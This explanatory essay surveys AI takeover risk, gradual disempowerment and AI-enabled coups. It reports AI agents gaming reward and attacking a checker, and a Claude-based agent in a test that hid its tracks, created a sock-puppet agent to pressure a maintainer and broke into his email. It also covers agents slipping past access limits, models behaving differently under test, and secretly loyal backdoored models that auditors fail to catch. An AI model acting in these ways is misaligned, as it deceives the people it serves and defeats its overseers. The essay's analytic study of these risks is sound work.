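Faster progress would not be dangerous in this way if the systems reliably did what people meant. Christiano thinks they may not, because of how companies train them. An agent earns reward for a high score on a task, so if it can get that score by cheating, training strengthens whatever led it to cheat.

Punishing cheating doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a developer can punish only the cheating it detects. A model can raise its score either by becoming honest or by hiding its cheating better. Christiano says that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The July agents expected a checker to reject dishonest answers and spent days trying to defeat it. Their behavior supports his claim but doesn't establish how often penalties backfire.

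Christiano offers another case that is more worrying in one respect. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts Christiano's description of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude model tried to complete a challenge by posting malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A human maintainer was blocking it. The agent covered its tracks and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

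Unlike the July agents, the Claude agent treated people as obstacles to overcome. But it was a single agent with a narrow task, and nothing in Field's account suggests that it sought power beyond what the task required.

Christiano argues that the same motive could lead a more capable system to seize power. A system that pursues a high score does better if nobody can discover its cheating, lower the score or stop the run. As its abilities grow, the surest way to protect the score may be to control the computers and people that could take it away. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that he expects such systems to come to treat humans as the main obstacle. They would then prefer people to be distracted or to rely on tools that the AI had already compromised.

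This step has the least direct evidence. Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Christiano, thinks many readers will reject the idea that a repeat of the July incident with a much stronger model could escalate beyond recovery. He lists other ways it might end: the AI might collect its reward and have no further interest in the cluster, it might decide the risks were too great, or people might notice in time.

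The dispute is over how far the system's goals extend beyond the task. An agent whose only goal is a high score on its current test has little to gain from controlling a government. There is more reason for an agent to secure its position if it has months of work ahead or wants to maximize all its future scores. Companies want agents that can work for longer, so agents with these longer-term goals may become more common. But nobody has observed an AI system genuinely forming a plan to take over, and the July agents did not use their control of OpenAI's computers for any larger purpose.

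Tests may not settle the matter either. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano's warning that AI systems can become aware they are being tested and already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano told the audience that neither reading models' chains of thought nor using weaker models to supervise stronger ones had yet proved effective. Patel reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. The plan, as he describes it, is partly to hope that AI systems solve the problem while improving themselves.

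### Whether superior intelligence is enough to take power

Christiano thinks an AI system that wanted control might begin by taking over one company, then spread to others and win human allies, until human institutions could no longer resist. He expects AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, politics, operating drones and robots, and developing new weapons.

Christiano's evidence is much stronger for some items on that list than for others. Hacking is well supported, since agents have already broken into real companies without being told to. The Claude agent's invented user is a small example of manipulation, but it involved only one maintainer, so it is weak evidence that AI could manipulate an electorate. The claims about robots and new weapons depend mostly on what systems much more capable than today's could do.

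Hinton supports the general point by comparing people supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. He says nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The analogy assumes that intelligence brings power, but professors don't generally rule countries, and a brilliant prisoner may stay in prison because someone else has the keys.

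Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection on the difference between an AI system's capability and its power to change its surroundings, and argue that people should concentrate on limiting its power. Engineers already know many ways to do this without first solving alignment, such as giving a program only the access it needs, monitoring it and installing controls that stop it automatically. They also stress that people become more capable as they use better tools, including AI, so a superintelligence would not be competing with unaided humans. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

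Christiano's scenario could happen even if the prediction about persuasion is correct, because it doesn't depend on that kind of persuasion. Gibbs quotes him saying that an AI system could "play off humans with conflicting goals". A general who accepted its help to defeat a rival, or a company that accepted its help to overtake a competitor, would be acting out of perceived self-interest. Invaders and usurpers have often found local allies in this way.

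The case for limiting access is stronger, but it depends on companies doing it well. OpenAI's agents got past the limits the company had set for them. Christiano also told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Constantin adds that Patel cited researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. If companies can't keep out amateurs, they may struggle to contain something better at hacking than their own staff. But these are ordinary security failures, and Christiano thinks companies could fix them in perhaps 6 to 12 months. It is unknown whether access limits would hold against superintelligence, but the current failures result from how little effort companies have put into those limits as well as from how capable AI has become.

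Another sceptic, the researcher and author Gary Marcus, thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible short-term scenario in which humanity dies out. Antena 3 contrasts his view with Christiano's warning, but doubting extinction does not by itself rebut the warning of a takeover, which humanity could survive. A critic would also have to show that people could keep or regain control.

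### Why people might not be able to switch it off

Turning the systems off is the obvious remedy, and OpenAI did so in July once it understood what was happening. Christiano argues that this would be much harder with more capable and more widely used systems.

People might not agree that there is an emergency. A government that tried to shut down AI would have to act drastically, and an AI system could spread confusion about why. An ordinary citizen might not know whether AI was out of control or whether a government or a technology company was abusing it. This confusion would be reasonable, because a ruler planning to seize power could use an AI emergency as a pretext. Fear of losing control to a small elite could therefore stop people from acting against the other outcome Kaczynski described, losing control to AI.

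People would also have much to lose by switching AI off. According to BetaKit, Christiano points out that refusing to use AI is risky when other people, companies and countries are using it. An army that switched off its systems would need to trust that its rivals had done the same. Kaczynski had already described an off switch that nobody dares to use, and Christiano adds that an opposing AI could encourage that hesitation.

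A developer that shuts down its own AI systems may also not end the danger, because someone who stole a model or the methods for building it could still be running others. Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States concludes further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, though he admits that few people share this view.

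The evidence for these difficulties comes mostly from human behaviour, much of it familiar from wars and arms races. How well an AI system would exploit these difficulties is conjecture. Shutting down a system is easiest before it is widespread and before anyone depends on it, but Christiano thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. Slower progress would give governments more chances to practise on less dangerous failures.

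### How likely he thinks it is

Christiano's estimates depend on the period they cover and on how companies behave, and press reports sometimes omit these conditions. El Diario de Sonora, for example, presents his 50-50 figure as his estimate for the coming years but omits that it assumes the fastest possible development. The oldest figure below comes from Bove (2023), *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*.

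| When he gave it | Estimate | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 to 20% chance of takeover with many or most humans dead | No deadline |
| September 2026 | 4% risk of loss of control | One year, all things considered |
| September 2026 | 15% risk of loss of control | Three years, all things considered |
| November 2026, lectures | "Something like a coin flip" for takeover | If companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can; no separate deadline |
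| November 2026, interview | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of takeover | One year |
| November 2026, interview | "Significantly more than" 10% for takeover | One year, if developers take no precautions that would slow them much |
| November 2026, interview | About one chance in three of superintelligence | One year, if development does not slow |

The best-known figure, 10%, is less exact than the headlines suggest. Christiano compared 10% with 1%, and the midpoint between them by ratio is about 3%, so his September estimate of 4% was also closer to 10% than to 1%. He has certainly become more worried, since he described the evidence from the following two months as large updates, but the interview doesn't establish that his estimate rose from 4% to exactly 10%.

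In the first lecture he said that any number for the risk expresses someone's subjective opinion, because there was no quantitative model to rely on and no set of similar past events to count. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), for example, quotes Hinton recommending 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number for the danger that AI wipes out humanity, but also saying in 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%.

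Christiano's numbers are useful for finding where people disagree. In his September statement, he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. He gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, so the risk for that year is well above 10% if companies continue at full speed. His overall figure is lower because companies might slow down or find better methods. Someone who accepted all of his other steps but gave superintelligence only a 1% chance of arriving within the year would put the risk of takeover by superintelligence below 1%. The forecast for next year therefore depends mainly on how fast AI research will accelerate. A person who rejects that forecast may still have to take the longer-term danger seriously.

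Some researchers think Christiano is too hopeful. Bensinger and colleagues present the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. They say that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that it will very likely pursue goals and that these will very likely be the wrong ones. To show how quickly a system can pass human level, they cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch and far surpassed human players within days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example supports the claim about ability much better than the claims about goals.

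The summer's events have not changed their minds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe the agents at OpenAI as autonomous swarms that chose leaders, pressured one another and made sacrifices for the group. This description makes the agents sound more united than they were, because they also got in one another's way.

MIRI and Christiano both expect that people would lose control of superintelligence if someone built it tomorrow. They differ more over whether anyone can improve alignment in time by working with successive generations of AI. Christiano thinks this could succeed if companies slow down enough. MIRI's researchers expect it to fail with anything like the field's current understanding, so they have little reason to value a slower version of the same plan.

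## Gradual disempowerment, in which no one seizes power

People could also lose control of their future while every AI system does exactly what its user asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without a hostile machine, a sudden leap in AI ability or a plot. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to lead a team at Anthropic, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that the risk is high.

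The idea resembles Kaczynski's drift into dependence, but Kulveit and colleagues also explain why institutions might stop serving people. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want today, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people alive and willing to take part. Every society so far has depended on people in this way, which makes the dependence easy to overlook. If AI does the work, these systems will no longer need people, and deliberate steering will weaken too, since a strike works only against an employer who needs the strikers.

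The paper applies "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems. A company's AI could be perfectly aligned with its managers while the economy as a whole moved away from what most people want.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Permanently disempowered people could still be numerous and well off.

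### The economy

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. People mostly produce things for other people. A café sells coffee because customers want it, and the customers can pay because somebody wants their work, so they get their coffee without anyone in the supply chain having to care about them.

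Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the more complicated work around those tasks to people. AI could eventually do that work too. Households would then no longer get most of their money from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. Workers could also no longer put pressure on companies by threatening not to work, and an industry so harmful that few people would work in it could use AI instead.

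Employers have several reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. They also pay payroll taxes on people and must obey minimum-wage and safety laws, which have few equivalents for AI. A student who expects machines to read X-rays soon has less reason to become a radiologist, and hospitals then need the machines more.

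People may get little warning from wages. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Jobs might also disappear suddenly. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical model of how firms combine people and machines, human employment changes smoothly if firms use both. But if each firm is either all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can make machine production cheaper and wipe out the human firms at once.

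In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of a much larger economy. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing could become unaffordable even if entertainment costs almost nothing.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly to argue that this need helped make governments responsive. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If so, competition between states contributed a good deal to democracy, and the same competition could weaken it once machines replace workers and soldiers.

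AI could replace each of these contributions. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated surveillance and weapons could do the work of people who might refuse an order. A government that can predict protests and break them up early has less reason to give in to protesters, so citizens would lose revolt as a last resort along with their leverage as taxpayers.

Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law requires. An oversight board might need more AI to check the answers.

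Rulers have their own reason to want AI officials, which don't take bribes or build rival power bases as long as someone controls them. That incentive seems to lead towards concentrated power rather than a world that nobody runs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a small group might gain power, but they doubt that anyone could closely oversee so much AI work done so quickly. Whether the people at the top would really be in charge depends on whether such oversight is possible.

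### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Until now, they have all needed people to carry them. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spreads because it helps those who adopt it. Harmful ideas spread too, but a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their communities. This put a rough limit on the damage a culture could do to its own members.

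The limit disappears if machines can write, recommend and respond to cultural material without people, because a harmful idea could then keep spreading after people lost interest in it. A small early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations and newspapers wrote about them. That text ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

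Human culture might even flourish while its influence declined. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

Gradual disempowerment could begin while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and the AI has shifted the values reflected in their work, important work could drift away from human values even while a person still approves it.

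*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the start of the spiral, because people's values determine how they govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the one work it cites for this dates from 2014. The wider argument doesn't need culture to come first. The cultural part is also the hardest to test, because culture shapes what people want. If AI companions change what someone expects from a friend, his satisfaction with them doesn't show whether he is better off.

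### Why the systems may fail to protect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that government and public opinion can work against people's interests, even though one might expect public opinion to make governments tax AI companies and share the money. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can likewise pay for more lobbying and advertising, and favourable laws then make it richer.

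Attempts to fix the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on it for income while it no longer depends on them for taxes. If it shields them from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they read and watch. Voters could demand more direct power over the state, but AI's influence on culture would then have more effect on the state's decisions.

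Competition puts those who hold back at a disadvantage, because rivals that rely on AI can move faster. In its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better. The directors keep the authority to overrule the systems but learn not to use it. Countries compete too, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence.

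This pressure has limits. Rich countries ban child labour and require paid leave. Both policies raise costs, but these countries haven't collapsed under competition from countries that do neither. Such rules survive because their cost is bearable. A rule that kept people in charge might cost a few per cent of output or nearly all of it, depending on how far AI outperforms them. The strength of the argument depends on the size of that gap, which nobody yet knows. A country could reverse course at modest cost early on, but later it would have to retrain people for work that nobody had done for years, while its rivals pulled ahead.

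### A worked example: the state's budget

In the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue. Most of that half comes from wages. Company taxes brought in 11.5% of tax revenue in 2022.

The example below is illustrative, not a forecast. It starts with a state that collects 100 units of revenue, half of it from a one-third tax on wages, so workers earn 150 and keep 100. The state then taxes the growing profits from AI and tops up household incomes to keep them at 100. Revenue from other taxes holds steady because people can still spend.

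| | Today | Labour tax base down by half | Labour tax base down by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labour | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Taxes on AI profits | 0 | 45 | 140 |
| Other taxes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 50% | 21% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if labour taxes fall by a tenth | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Extra labour tax from a schooling programme that costs 3 and raises wages by a tenth | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
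| After-tax wages | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| State support that keeps household income at 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |

In the last column the state is twice as rich and households are no poorer, but the dependence between them has reversed. A strike that would have cost the treasury 5% of its revenue now costs it 0.5%. The schooling programme, which costs 3, used to bring in 5 in extra tax and now brings in 1. It still breaks even, but only because higher wages also save the state 2 in household support, and a government willing to cut that support could save the 2 without the schools. Part of what the state collects in other taxes is its own payments coming back. Households get 80% of their income from the state, so its threats against them are far more effective than theirs against it.

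The situation in the middle column may be the most politically dangerous. After paying household support, the state has 70 units left for everything else, compared with 100 at the start. The government would be tempted to cut the support just as people came to need it.

The example assumes that the state can tax AI profits, but a country whose citizens buy AI from foreign companies could lose wage taxes and gain little in return. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore proposes that governments tax AI use early, before they lose their reason to look after citizens. The example also leaves out voting. A government might pay for schools because voters want them, regardless of the financial return, and its fiscal incentives would matter less as long as voters could remove it.

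### The comparison with oil states

Some governments, most of them oil sellers, already get their income largely from sources other than their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the AI version of this problem, in which governments and companies that get their income from AI lose their reason to invest in people.

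Oil states are the best available test of this idea, and the evidence from them is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring democracy from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion and other factors, Ross estimated that oil would lower the score by 1.5 points in a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995. He found at least limited support for three explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of them. It also pays for more police and soldiers, and it lets a country grow rich without the social changes that usually encourage democracy.

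Exports of food and other farm products didn't have the same effect. Farming employs many more people for the same income, and the money mostly goes to private owners instead of the state. This fits the idea that rulers treat people better when they need those people's work and taxes.

But a footnote in Ross's paper weakens its main result. When he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with its own past, the influence of oil was no longer statistically significant. Oil states may have been less democratic for other, long-standing reasons. Haber and Menaldo pursued this criticism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some of their results suggested a "resource blessing".

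Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over these profits by nationalising the industry or renegotiating their contracts.

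If this explanation is right, AI would make a government less dependent on its citizens only if the government could collect the profits. If AI companies kept most of the profits, as the foreign oil companies once did, the government would still need its citizens' taxes. But the companies would not need the citizens' work, and power might move to the companies instead.

A state can have a great deal of oil and remain democratic, as Norway has. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a capable civil service, when it found oil. Oil now provides about 30% of its state revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Ross saw no antidemocratic effect of large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. *Oil discoveries and democracy* describes the research on existing democracies as ambiguous, with some studies finding that oil makes them more stable.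 Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that a huge discovery in Guyana has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

There is therefore much better evidence that oil helps autocracies last than that it turns democracies into autocracies. This weakens the comparison, because most of the leading AI companies are in a democracy. But Norway is only a partial test, because Norwegians still do most of the country's work and serve as its police, judges and soldiers, and their government could not function without them.

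Losing democracy also doesn't have to mean losing a decent life. Oman's record contradicts the token-tax paper's claim that most people there, and in Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person and was also under a long-serving autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear revolt. Omanis could not vote the sultan out, but he still had to worry about them. Automated surveillance and policing could remove that worry, so AI might take away a ruler's reason to share.

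### Owning capital, voting and being warned

People without jobs could still own shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund. This would provide an income for those who owned enough, but many people own little or nothing, and someone would have to give them a stake while they could still insist on it. Ownership may also fail to preserve influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats stayed comfortable for a long time, so the example is much better evidence that people would lose relative power than that they would go hungry.

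The vote is a stronger protection. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and rarely strike, but democratic governments take great care not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that votes may count for less when officials rely on AI for every practical decision, and that governments would face weaker consequences for taking rights away. But both dangers come later. While officials, police and courts are still human, voters can pass laws that protect their position. The argument is therefore stronger as a reason for democracies to act early than as a prediction that they cannot act.

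Another reason 80,000 Hours lists for thinking the problem might solve itself is that AI systems aligned with their users would warn them. A good AI adviser could tell a minister that a policy would leave citizens powerless, which would help if nobody had noticed what was happening. Warnings would not help much if everyone had noticed but whoever stopped first would lose out to rivals. An AI system aligned with a company's managers might correctly advise them that the company will go bankrupt unless they replace their staff.

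AI could help more by making agreements easier. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would bargain on people's behalf, along with better forecasting tools. If rival companies or governments could verify one another's promises, they might slow down together.

Economists have a different objection, based on comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, people can still gain by specialising in the work where AI's lead is smallest, because AI capacity used for that work can't be used for something more valuable. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose that AI can do an hour of someone's work for 40 cents of computing power. An employer who can buy as much computing power as they want won't pay that person more than 40 cents an hour for the same result. If chips or electricity are scarce, the price of AI work rises, and so can the wage.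 Comparative advantage therefore protects people for as long as AI capacity is hard to expand. People may also prefer a human teacher or nurse even when AI can do the job as well, but they need an income to pay for one.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to the whole story. He thinks that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval, possibly before the technology itself does.

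He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to resist, but they give much less attention to a popular backlash than to the forces that would defeat one. But people won't necessarily win a conflict. Workers who resist while companies still need them have a good chance of getting concessions. The same resistance twenty years later might achieve nothing, and a government frightened by unrest might automate its police sooner.

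People also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. 80,000 Hours allows that people might flourish under benevolent AI management, or one day choose to leave the future to AI systems they admire, but it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, and they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate of the chance of extinction by this kind of route was 50%. The argument about incentives doesn't by itself show that people who lost influence would die out, since a very rich economy could keep everyone alive with a tiny fraction of its output.

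### How the change might show

The argument assumes that AI will replace people across most of the economy. When Kulveit and colleagues published it in January 2025, labour's share of American output was steady, with no sign of such replacement. But they expect people to lose influence gradually, through many small shifts in different institutions, so no single statistic would show the loss.

"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking changes in the economy, culture and politics. The economic measures include AI's own share of output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money they spend without supervision. The cultural measure is how much of the most widely consumed material people still create. The political measures are the use of AI in courts and security forces, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough guide to whether people can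 still understand them.

A rise in these measures would not prove that people were losing influence. A doctor who checks her diagnoses with AI may have more control over her work than before. Kulveit and colleagues list how helpful assistance differs from displacement as one of the open questions for researchers.

A fall in spending on human skills might give an earlier warning. If employers and students act on what they expect AI to do, training will decline before AI can do the work. Companies that stop hiring beginners will have fewer experienced people in ten years, and may have no one who could take the work back from AI.

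## How a small group could use AI to stage a coup

In an AI-enabled coup, unlike in gradual disempowerment, someone sets out to take power, with the help of AI systems that obey them. The fullest account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report argues that a few people, or even one, could overthrow the government of an established democracy. It assumes AI that is far more capable than the systems of 2025, can outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and can run robots that do a soldier's job.

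### What a coup has needed so far

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Very few happened in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a problem of coordination among soldiers. Hardly any of them want to fight their own comrades, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Their opinion of the government matters less than their guess about what everyone else will do. Davidson explains the theory in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

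An army's response to a coup is hard to predict when each officer's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. As a simplified example, suppose an army has 1,000 officers, and each will join a coup if he expects at least 500 others to join. If they all expect 50 to join, nobody does and the coup fails. If they all expect 600, everybody joins and it succeeds. The officers may dislike the government equally in both cases.

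The plotters therefore mainly need to change what officers expect. They seize radio stations and announce that the old government has fallen, and they occupy important buildings to make the claim believable. They may also call the top commanders together and tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as consent. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest preferred the government, because the government's supporters would be in danger if they tried to find out who agreed with them.

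The plotters then have to run the country. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent. Its soldiers could not do the work of everyone who had stopped cooperating.

AI could remove both obstacles. A robot doesn't try to guess which side will win unless someone designs it to, so a plotter with loyal robots has less need to bluff. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with the loyalty of only 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. But robots could also make coups harder. Robots designed to refuse illegal orders might ignore a false radio broadcast that would win over human officers.

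### Machines that obey one leader

Forethought calls its first risk factor singular loyalty, meaning that AI systems openly put one leader's wishes first. This removes the check that subordinates can provide by refusing an order, carrying it out slowly or telling the press.

AI designed to be loyal to one leader could make a coup possible only if it is good enough to replace soldiers and officials, institutions use it widely, and it obeys him reliably, including when he breaks the law. It may not be that obedient, since Anthropic found that some current models secretly interfered with AI research they were supposed to be carrying out.

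A leader can acquire such a workforce without planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will follow illegal orders. In another scenario, managers at an AI company reject ethical limits on an AI that works as an engineer, because the limits would slow its work. The AI will then do anything legal, which may include planting hidden loyalties in the next model.

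The law may not prevent this. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that the US Constitution clearly intends to limit a president's control over the armed forces, but that its framers never considered a robot army. He was not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one that obeyed only the president. A president could also argue that he is commander-in-chief and that drones have never checked whether an order was legal.

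Autocrats have another reason to want such systems. The essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes a trade-off between loyalty and competence. A general who wins wars is also well placed to overthrow the ruler, so dictators have often promoted mediocre people and accepted bad government. Machines that were both competent and always loyal would end this trade-off.

According to the essay, this probably won't work, because rulers would still depend on the people who build and maintain the machines, as they do with military drones. A ruler can watch and reward fifty engineers much more easily than 100,000 soldiers, but each engineer could do him far more damage than a soldier could.

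### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work for the institution that uses it. Colleagues, auditors and army buyers would reject a system that openly served someone else, but hiding the loyalty keeps their inspections from catching it.

Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company who has already replaced his researchers with obedient AI. He could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then help build the next and pass on that loyalty, until an army bought a system descended from them. The company's models might have spent years working out how to pass the army's tests before the army ran them.

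The loyalty would have to survive every test, including tests invented after the company trained the model. Davidson gives the example of someone discovering a better test five years later, when the company still has the old model in storage. Records of the training data might also expose the plot. Davidson thinks this uncertainty could deter a company leader until quite late in the development of superintelligence.

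Experiments since the report have tested part of this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users to take harmful action if they already held extreme views that, when acted on, would help the politician. Otherwise, the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

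The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user didn't hold such views, and in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician stood to benefit.

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could find the secret loyalty by talking to the models, without looking inside them. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew what triggered this one. When auditors knew the politician's name, the most successful combination of technique and model revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts, and many combinations revealed nothing. Knowing everything raised the rate but also caused false alarms. An automated auditor got loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest model that had not been trained to be loyal.

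Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read 100 random samples from each of several data sets and rated how worrying they were. In the set with the fewest planted examples, about 3%, one of the three top-rated samples was planted. In a set with four times as many, five of the seven top-rated samples were. Finding one planted example would justify an investigation. But the numbers are tiny, and they measure how often the top ratings were right, not how many planted examples the checker missed. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might write training data that looks harmless.

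In April 2025, Forethought offered the reassurance that the deception researchers could train into AI was basic and easy to discover. These results count against that, because auditors who can only talk to a model now seem to need a good idea of what they are looking for. However, Lamerton and Roger's models only encouraged users who were already extreme. They didn't plan anything, pass a loyalty on to other models or decide for themselves when to act. The behavior also appeared less reliably in conversations unlike the prepared ones, and it took far more training to instil than a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response.

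Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies secret loyalties by how wide a range of situations triggers them and how freely the model chooses what to do. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's work is near the low end of both scales. A model that could help with a coup would have to be much further along both, because nobody could write its instructions years in advance.

Auditors who can look inside a model may do better. Lamerton and Roger didn't try this, but they describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into it. Methods that examine the model's internal workings could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, have since built 56 models with hidden behaviors,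 including secret geopolitical loyalties, to compare auditing techniques. Researchers don't yet know whether they can reliably detect or remove a sophisticated loyalty.

There is no public evidence that anyone has planted a secret loyalty in a leading commercial model. The closest case in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is a widely available model that consistently looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This was undisclosed favouritism, but users noticed it, and it doesn't show that anybody intended it. The paper also argues that defenders have an advantage because only a limited number of people could plausibly be behind a secret loyalty, so auditors can test for each. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this will help less than one might hope, since most attempts failed even with the right name.

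Fear of punishment may deter some attempts. *AI Integrity* (2026) expects an insider who tampered with a model to face criminal prosecution, but a foreign state to face only diplomatic costs and possible sanctions. It assumes that an insider has only his own access and skills, which wouldn't be true of an executive with a large AI workforce.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

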